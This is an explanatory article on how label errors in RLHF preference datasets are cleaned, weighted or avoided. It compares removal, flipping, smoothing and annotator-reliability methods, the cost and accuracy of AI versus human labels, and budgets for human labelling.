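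A better test is to correct the suspect labels and then train on the whole dataset. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with versions trained with the suspect labels flipped or treated as less certain. The ordinary model did better on the original held-out labels, though its accuracy peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. On labels from GPT-4, and on pairs where those labels matched the annotators', its accuracy fluctuated while that of the corrected versions stayed steady. The corrections may have removed annotators' mistakes, or they may have removed preferences that GPT-4's labels don't reflect.

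The corrections also made PPO more stable. When the researchers removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, models trained with the ordinary reward model began to drift rapidly late in training, while those trained with the corrected reward models drifted at a steady rate. GPT-4 judged the models trained with corrected reward models much better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

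### Flipping every contradiction

*RLTHF* made a more drastic correction, flipping every pair with a negative margin: 25% of HH and 20% of the Reddit summaries. It then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, once on the original labels and once on the flipped ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each version's answers with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts.

Flipping raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries, though the second increase is small enough to be due to chance. The paper concludes that flipping corrected more labels than it made wrong.

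Flipping every label that contradicts the reward model, though, makes all the labels match its choices. The experiment therefore compares the annotators' labels with the reward model's, and the error rate after flipping is the reward model's error rate. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pairs if the reward model is right on 85% of them and its mistakes are independent of the annotators'.

| What happens to contradictions | Wrong labels if 16.4% were wrong at first | Wrong labels if 3% were wrong at first |
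|---|---|---|
| Kept | 164 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 |
| Removed | 25 of 736 | 5 of 829 |
| Flipped | 150 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |

Flipping barely improves the noisier dataset and makes the cleaner one five times worse. Removal reduces the error rate in both but also discards many correct labels. Flipping a label is better than leaving it alone only if it is more likely wrong than right, so flipping makes most sense for the few pairs with the most negative margins.

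The gain on HH suggests that the reward model's labels were better for training than the annotators', or at least more consistent. *RLTHF* uses the flipped labels as the correct answers in all its other experiments, so a "human" label in those experiments is the answer this reward model preferred.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) directly compared removing suspect labels with flipping them. Their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, applies 13 cleaning methods to four datasets: HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference version of HelpSteer2. For each combination, they trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen answers, trained it further with DPO, and used a separate reward model to score its answers to test prompts.

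Ten of the methods combine a way of finding suspect pairs with a treatment, either removal or flipping. Five ways of finding them appear in the table below:

- GPT-4o scores both answers, and a pair is suspect if the rejected one scores higher.
- Eight reward models trained on the dataset score each pair, and those with the lowest average margins are suspect.
- Six public reward models vote on each pair, and it is suspect if all six score the rejected answer higher.
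- The same six models vote, but four votes are enough.
- A language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict each answer, and a pair is suspect if the chosen answer compares badly with the rejected one.

Yeh and Li tested the margin and prediction methods with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs treated as suspect, and reported the best result. The voting method comes from the same position paper as the three-person re-reading of 160 HH pairs. Cleaning HH by voting takes less than six hours on four high-end chips, and the GPT-4o method costs about $350. Having a person judge every pair again would cost about $400,000 at the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier.

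Each cell gives the average reward after removal, then after flipping. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| How suspect pairs were found | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| GPT-4o | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Reward margin | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
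| All six votes | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Majority vote | 7.287 / 7.010 | 4.253 / 4.028 | 8.478 / 3.179 | 6.834 / 5.458 |
| Answer prediction | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |

Removing suspect labels beat flipping them in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Removal beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13 of the 20, and flipping did so in three. Majority-vote removal was the only one of the 13 methods that improved on the original data in all four datasets.

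It also worked fairly well in other settings. With seven other training algorithms in place of DPO, it raised the average reward in 26 of 28 cases. With four other base models, it helped in every case on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

Some of the results are hard to believe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models voted against cut the reward from 6.318 to 3.273. Majority-vote removal takes out all of those pairs and more, yet it raised the reward to 8.478. Three of the 13 methods scored about 3.2 on this dataset and the rest scored above 5, which looks more like a few training runs failing than a gradual effect of label quality. One of the three is majority-vote flipping, so bad labels may not entirely explain its fall to 3.179.

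A gain after removal also doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. Two of the remaining methods don't use the labels and keep only about 6,000 pairs, chosen for complex or varied prompts. On HH, they discarded 96% of the data and still scored 6.720 and 6.770, better than margin-based removal. Every run made a single pass through its data, so a smaller dataset also meant less training, which may have helped. Yeh and Li would have needed to remove the same number of pairs at random to test this.

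Majority-vote flipping raised the reward on HH to 7.010. Flipping keeps the number of pairs the same, so this gain can't be due to less training. The gain is therefore better evidence of wrong labels in HH than the larger gain from removal.

### Why the experiments disagree about flipping

Yeh and Li argue that flipping repairs only plain mislabels, and that many suspect pairs have other problems. If both answers help a burglar, for example, flipping the label still teaches the target model to prefer one of two bad answers. They also read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as suspect and 50 that it had not. The suspect pairs tended to have poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Some suspect pairs had correct labels, and flipping made those labels wrong.

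Flipping probably also helps more when the original dataset has more errors. Nvidia had already dropped HelpSteer2 pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, so when a reward model's prediction conflicts with a remaining label, the prediction is more likely to be wrong. All five flipping methods lowered the reward on HelpSteer2. HH typically had one crowdworker per pair and no such filter, and flipping has worked best on it in both PrefCleanBench and *RLTHF*.

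Yeh and Li's procedure may also have made flipping look worse than it would elsewhere. They first trained the model to imitate the chosen answers, so flipping a correct label gave the model a worse answer to copy as well as a reversed comparison. *RLTHF* appears to have used the same starting model for both its DPO runs, so flipping affected only the comparisons.

The best evidence for flipping comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data for reward models. The researchers trained reward models on filtered data, then added back discarded pairs with the labels flipped, which improved the reward model at every stage. This compares flipping directly with removal, which *RLTHF* didn't do. But the researchers flipped only pairs whose labels had failed both a human check and a language model check, a much stricter standard than a negative margin.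 They also measured the quality of the reward model, not of a target model trained with it.

These results are compatible if the effect of flipping a label depends on how certain it is that the label is wrong. On HH, with the same target model and judge, margin-based flipping lowered the reward to 5.248, while majority-vote flipping raised it. The margin method used eight reward models trained on HH's own labels, including the wrong ones, while the majority vote used six external reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark.

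### Reward models judging reward models

PrefCleanBench uses reward models to select which labels to change and another reward model to score the result. If they all favour long, neatly formatted answers, cleaning the data will raise the score whether or not people prefer the new answers.

Yeh and Li used a judge that wasn't one of the six voters. Two further reward models also gave majority-vote removal the highest score in most cases, though one of them belongs to the same family as one of the voters. GPT-4o also compared answers to 200 test prompts, and rated the model trained on majority-cleaned HH data as good as or better than the original 70.5% of the time. Ties count as successes here, so a rate just above 50% could still mean that the model got worse. Majority-vote flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 55% by this measure even though it halved the average reward.

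People checked only 50 HH prompts. Yeh and Li report that these human judgements agreed closely with GPT-4o's, but don't say how often people preferred the model trained on cleaned data. They acknowledge that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it flagged.

The other experiments have similar problems: Wang and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4 to judge answers, and *RLTHF* on Claude. Using a language model as the judge is less circular than using the reward model that changed the labels, but the two may still be biased towards the same kinds of answer. Having three people compare 500 pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote them, would cost $3,750 at $2.50 per judgement, far less than labelling most preference datasets.

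Flipping lowered the scores on HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which circularity can't easily explain. Replacing an annotator's choice with the reward models' choice should raise the scores from a judge with similar preferences. On PKU-SafeRLHF, all three reward models used as judges scored the answers lower after majority-vote flipping. The gains on HH are more suspect, because a shared bias would also raise scores.

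### Keeping a label but trusting it less

A team that isn't sure whether a label is wrong can keep it and reduce its influence. Label smoothing does this by treating each label as if it had a small chance α of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) × ln(sigmoid(reward margin)) − α × ln(sigmoid(−reward margin))

With α at 10%, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, where the reward model is 90% sure of the label. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows. But smoothing offers little protection against a label the reward model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −3, the gradient moving the scores towards the label has a size of 0.95 under the ordinary loss and 0.85 with smoothing. Smoothing has more effect at a margin of +3, where it narrows the gap between the scores instead of widening it.

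Wang and colleagues found that label smoothing helped with the lowest-margin tenth of HH, where they thought most labels were wrong. It also helped with the highest-margin tenth, where the ordinary loss quickly fell to zero as the reward model learned superficial patterns. It made almost no difference to pairs with margins near zero. In their full training runs, they smoothed only the labels with negative margins, so the ordinary loss still applied to most pairs.

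Cleaning can still help when the training method is designed to tolerate noisy labels. PrefCleanBench includes one such method, a version of DPO called rDPO. Without cleaning, rDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and majority-vote removal improved its scores on all four.

### Leaving out the labels that don't fit

Pan and colleagues developed SelectiveRM, a method for choosing which labels to ignore while a reward model trains. The model learns from single answers labelled good or bad. SelectiveRM matches these labelled answers with the model's predictions using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is small when two answers have similar content and the label on one is close to the prediction for the other.

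Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, including the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the labels and leaves out those that fit worst. For example, if nine similar explanations of photosynthesis are labeled "good" and a tenth is labeled "bad", the tenth label fits poorly and will probably be left out. This helps if the annotator made a mistake, but it discards a correct label if the tenth explanation contains a subtle error that the others don't.

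Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after flipping some of the labels, and scored it against the original labels. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best existing method tested | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM without comparing content | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
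| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of SelectiveRM's improvement over ordinary training came from leaving labels out, and comparing the content of answers added a little more. Its advantage over the best existing method is small. When the researchers used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its safety score on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, was 0.745 with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with ordinary training. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses.

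SelectiveRM works best when the share of labels it leaves out is close to the true error rate. Researchers know that rate when they add the errors themselves, but not in a real dataset. Pan and colleagues also note that the method depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. If most annotators trust broken links, the correct labels will be the ones inconsistent with the rest.

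### Weighing annotators by reliability

When several people have labelled each pair, a team can use their past agreement to decide whom to believe. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability and each pair's true label together. The method starts with a rough estimate of the true labels and calculates how often each annotator agrees with it. It then revises the labels, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

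If the verdict is a tie, the method drops the pair. DPO then trains on the remaining pairs, with more weight on those where reliable annotators agreed. The difference is modest. In the main version, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two split between equally reliable annotators gets 0.51.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on MultiPref with and without each part of the method. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model.

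| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% |
| Without the pairs annotators were least confident about | 36.1% |
| Weighting only | 35.8% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% |
| Both | 38.3% |

Most of the gain came from estimating the verdicts, which also changed how many pairs were dropped. Under a simple vote, 12% of MultiPref pairs were ties, compared with 29% under the new method. The benefit may have come largely from removing ambiguous pairs, though removing the pairs annotators were unsure about helped much less.

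On HelpSteer2, the method raised DPO's win rate from 28.8% to 31.8%. The model had scored 30.3% before any preference training, so ordinary DPO had made it slightly worse. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone whose label came first in the list as one person, everyone whose label came second as another, and so on. They found some consistent differences between these positions, but the scores can't show which individuals were careful.

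The method also assumes that every pair has one correct label, so it gives less weight to an annotator with firm but unusual tastes, even on factual questions they answer correctly.

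## Whether cheaper labelling can replace or target human work

Cleaning a dataset can only improve labels that someone has already paid for. Developers can instead use AI feedback, where a language model does the labelling at a small fraction of the human price. They can replace all human labels this way, or use the model for easy pairs and have human annotators label the hard ones.

### What an AI label costs

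*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, the Google paper that priced a human label at $0.67, puts an AI label at $0.06. The estimate uses GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written. On average, each comparison took 830 tokens of input and 61 tokens of reasoning, and the researchers ran it twice, with the answers in opposite orders:

AI label = 2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) ÷ 1,000 = $0.057

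For the human label, they multiplied the 304 words in a typical post and its two summaries by Google Cloud's list price:

human label = 304 × $0.11 ÷ 50 = $0.67

The human label therefore costs about 11 times as much. But the comparison uses GPT-4's price as a stand-in for that of Google's PaLM 2, which produced the labels. The estimate also excludes the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling.

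*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a far larger gap at the Chinese company Tencent. Three annotators together cost ¥6.3 per pair (roughly 90 US cents), while GPT-3.5 labelled all nine answers to a prompt for about ¥0.32. Nine answers make 36 pairs, which should cost ¥226.80 at the human rate, but the paper gives about ¥150 and doesn't explain the difference. Human labelling therefore cost about 470 or 710 times as much, depending on which total is used. The gap is wider than Google's partly because GPT-3.5 was much cheaper than GPT-4 and because three people judged each pair. Neither price includes the human evaluators who then checked samples of the AI labels.

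Lambert's book now puts the cost of an AI label below $0.01, compared with $1 or more for a human label. At one cent each, labels for all 160,800 of Anthropic's training pairs would cost about $1,600, so accuracy matters far more than price.

### How often AI labels match human ones

Kutalev and Markoff tried to automate their labelling with GPT-4 and their own 29-billion-parameter model. The AI labels matched their annotators' labels about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Other studies found much higher agreement, at least for some tasks.

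| Labelling model | Pairs | Matched human labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | Reddit summaries, confident human labels only | 78.0% | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| PaLM 2 L | Anthropic's harmlessness data | 72.1% | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| PaLM 2 L | Anthropic's helpfulness data | 69.1% | *RLAIF vs. RLHF* |
| GPT-3.5 | Open questions | 78.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | Mathematics | 55.6% | Li and colleagues |
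| GPT-3.5 | Multiple-choice questions | 48.1% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | PPE Preference, a test of human preferences | 67.7% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | PPE Preference | 67.3% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

Errors in the human labels probably don't explain Kutalev and Markoff's result. If 16.4% of those labels were wrong, a model that judged 80% of pairs correctly would still match about 70% of the labels.

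The mix of tasks is a better explanation. GPT-3.5 ranged from good to useless depending on the type of question, and Kutalev and Markoff's data covered ten types, including classification and information extraction. Their criteria also varied by type, so a model that judged casual chat on truthfulness would often disagree with a careful annotator.

The order of the answers can also affect a model's labels. When the Google researchers swapped the two answers, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%. A model that always picked the first answer would match half the labels in a randomly ordered dataset. Position bias could well have affected the 29-billion-parameter model, though it is a less likely explanation for GPT-4's results.

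Kutalev and Markoff don't report their prompt, the number of pairs or whether they swapped the order of the answers. Their trial is a good reason for developers to test AI labels on their own data, but weak evidence that AI labels don't work in general.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. The three 2026 models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* were each right on 91–93% of that study's pairs. Those pairs differ from the ones in the table, so the gap between the older and newer models' scores doesn't measure the improvement. Wrong human labels also limit how high any model can score on tests like those in the table.

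### Whether the trained models are as good

AI labels can differ from human ones and still train an equally good model. The Google researchers trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels, then had people judge the results. The two kinds of model did about equally well in direct comparisons, with those trained on AI labels winning 50% on summaries and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, people rated 88% of answers from the model trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human labels.

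Adding AI labels to the human ones didn't help. On summaries, a model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, and one trained on human labels alone beat it 74% of the time. The difference could be due to chance.

Cheap labels can also keep labels from becoming outdated. In another experiment, a language model replaced the reward model and scored each new answer during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained in the usual way with the same AI labeller.

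Li and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5's labels. People preferred the newly trained model's answers in side-by-side comparisons but found fewer of them satisfactory. The satisfaction rate fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 answers across the 240 test prompts. Li and colleagues attribute the preference to better style and the drop to more factual mistakes.

They then gave GPT-3.5 the correct answers to the mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It first checked which answers were right and ranked those above the wrong ones, then compared the reasoning only among the right answers. Agreement with people rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice, for only ¥0.03 more per prompt. That price doesn't include writing the correct answers, which a company may have to pay people to do for its own questions. The satisfaction rate ended 2.08 points, or five answers, above where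 it started, so both changes could be partly chance.

### Noise and bias

Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but less biased, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased.

The evidence supports the rule on noise. GPT-4 split its choices evenly on only 3% of pairs when *Elephant in the Room* asked it about each pair four times. People in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own choice only 68% of the time after three days. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because the answers it was given always appeared in the same order.

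The evidence on bias is more mixed, because people have strong biases too, some of them the same as the models'. GPT-3.5 tended to score detailed, attractive answers higher even when they were wrong. Li and colleagues' human evaluators also preferred the better-styled model, although its answers were less often satisfactory. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in confident answers, and Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded links they hadn't opened.

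Developers can also remove some AI biases cheaply once they know about them. For example, they can correct for a bias towards answers in a certain position by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. This takes only one more AI judgement per pair, which is much cheaper than persuading hundreds of annotators to open every link.

### Giving people only the doubtful pairs

If AI labels are good enough on easy pairs, people need to judge only the rest. *RLTHF* describes a way to find those pairs with a reward model:

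1. GPT-4o labels every pair, using a description of the task and the criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by reward margin.
3. They find the two places where the sorted margins change sharply. Above the upper one, called the elbow, they trust the AI labels. Below the lower one, called the knee, labels are most likely to be wrong.
4. They flip the labels with the most negative margins. If the elbow is at a margin of +2, the cut-off for flipping is −2.
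5. Starting from that cut-off, people label a batch of doubtful pairs.
6. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from a safe distance above the knee. They then sort the pairs again and repeat the process.

To save more work, the researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the whole set. People had to label only 6% of Anthropic's HH data and 7% of the Reddit summaries. The HH share is about 9,700 labels, which would cost roughly $24,000 at the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier. Having people label every HH pair would cost about $400,000.

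Accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% on HH, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. The researchers then trained a model on each set of labels with DPO, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's.

| Labels used for training | Win rate on HH | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
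| GPT-4o, with human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| "Human" labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The results suggest that choosing the right pairs matters, since the same number of human labels on random pairs helped much less. But the experiment simulated its human labels by flipping every existing label that contradicted a reward model, so the simulated annotators always agreed with the preferences that model had already learned. Real annotators would make many mistakes on the doubtful pairs, which are often the hardest, so 6% is probably a best case.

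How developers use the human labels matters as much as which pairs they choose. In a test that started from a weaker model's labels, accuracy on HH rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds. It reached only 75.8% when the researchers stopped repeating the human labels and let in more of the doubtful AI labels, because the few corrections had little effect among so many wrong labels.

The reward model will learn any bias that most of the AI labels share, just as it does with human labels, so the affected pairs will end up in the trusted region above the elbow. The pairs that people check in that region make up less than 0.1% of the whole dataset, or at most about 160 pairs in HH. These checks should reveal a serious misunderstanding of the task, but they could easily miss a moderate bias.

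*Hybrid Preferences* also divides the work, routing each pair to either a person or a language model. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could simply divide it by task. Their AI labels were useful for open questions but not for multiple-choice questions without known answers, and a developer could learn this from a few hundred human labels per task.

### Using human labels to guide AI labels

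*Skywork-Reward-V2* used human labels mainly to check and guide AI labellers. It started with 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million.

People worked only on the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs in eight rounds. They checked labels under detailed instructions, using search engines for facts and running code with an AI assistant's help, but made the final decision themselves. The researchers then tested a reward model on these human-checked pairs. They retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for each one the model got wrong, and fewer for those it got right with confidence.

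Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs and combined their verdicts. The prompt for each pair included similar pairs that people had already labelled. A single human label could therefore influence many AI labels and the reward model trained on them. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. On PPE Preference, it matched people's choices 70.6% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. The researchers report that human labels, AI labels guided by them, and strict instructions all contributed to the improvement.

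### Paying for better human work

Developers can also try to get better labels from the people they already pay. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare expert checks with repeated pairs. If *q* is again the share of pairs an annotator judges carefully, their agreement with themselves is:

self-agreement = (1 + q × (1 − d)) ÷ 2

Here *d* measures how unstable a careful annotator's choices are, from 0 if they always repeat their choices to 1 if they repeat only half of them. If *d* is 0.1, a careful annotator repeats 95% of their choices, and an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats 86%. If careful annotators agree with an expert 72.6% of the time, the same two people differ by only 4.5 points in expert agreement, compared with 9 points in repeated choices, so repeats are twice as informative.

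Repeats lose that advantage if careful people often change their minds. If everyone had judged carefully, the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would imply a *d* of 0.64, which would make repeats slightly worse than the expert check.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways to pay annotators for good scores. With a pass-or-fail bonus, an annotator safely above the pass mark gains little from more care and will tend to ease off. With proportional pay, which rises steadily with the score, extra care always earns something. In their model, the company loses value because it can't observe effort directly. Increasing the number of checked labels from 100 to 400 cuts this loss by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

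These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that careless annotators guess at random. A real annotator who is paid for consistency could get a perfect score and full pay by always choosing the longer answer, without reading either one.

Hidden questions with known answers make this trick harder. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model to find pairs with an obvious winner that annotators couldn't easily distinguish from ordinary pairs. In most of the six datasets, the reward model agreed with more than 90% of human labels on the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

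The researchers tested these hidden questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants, and compared them with the usual attention checks, such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the hidden questions correctly were more accurate on other pairs than those who missed any, and this gap was larger than the corresponding gap for attention checks. Both groups could earn a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether a bonus improves their work.

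Requiring a perfect score on 20 clear questions is also harsh. An annotator who guesses on a third of the pairs has only a 2.6% chance of passing, but one who makes mistakes on 2% of them would still fail about a third of the time. Because the questions are easy, they test attention more than skill. An annotator could answer them all correctly and still miss a false statement in a confident answer.

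### What $25,000 buys

If a team pays $2.50 per judgement, $25,000 buys 10,000 judgements. The team could buy one label for each of 10,000 pairs, or three labels for each of 3,333 pairs and take the majority. It could also buy one label per pair, find the labels that contradict a reward model's predictions, and pay a second annotator to settle each of those cases.

The example makes these assumptions:

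- Every pair has one right answer, and each annotator is wrong 16.4% of the time.
- The reward model is right on 85% of pairs and didn't train on the pairs it scores.
- All mistakes are independent of each other.
- The second annotator doesn't see the first label or know why the pair needs another look, and their choice is final.
- Writing the answers, running the reward model and managing the project cost nothing extra.

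As before, the reward model disagrees with 265 of every 1,000 labels and agrees with 25 wrong ones. The second annotator gets 43 of the 265 wrong, which together with those 25 leaves 68 wrong labels. The last column of the table is the number of pairs multiplied by (1 − 2 × error rate)², the earlier rule for how much random errors reduce a dataset's value.

| Plan | Judgements per pair | Pairs | Wrong labels | Worth in perfectly labelled pairs |
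|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 1 | 10,000 | 16.4% | about 4,500 |
| Majority of three | 3 | 3,333 | 7.2% | about 2,400 |
| One label, then re-label contradictions | 1.26 | 7,906 | 6.8% | about 5,900 |

Re-labelling the contradictions gives roughly the same error rate as triple labelling for less than half the price per pair. Triple labelling comes last because its cleaner labels don't make up for having a third as many pairs.

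The advantage of re-labelling contradictions over buying single labels depends on the reward model's accuracy. If the model is right on only 70% of pairs, the two are worth about the same. Re-labelling also gains little when mistakes cluster on hard pairs. In the earlier example with half easy and half hard pairs, single labels are worth about 4,500 perfect pairs and re-labelling about 4,600, while triple labelling is worth only 1,900.

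Triple labelling does better when the pairs are expensive, for example because experts write the prompts. If each new pair costs an extra $5, single and triple labelling are both equivalent to about 1,500 perfectly labelled pairs, and re-labelling contradictions is equivalent to about 2,300.
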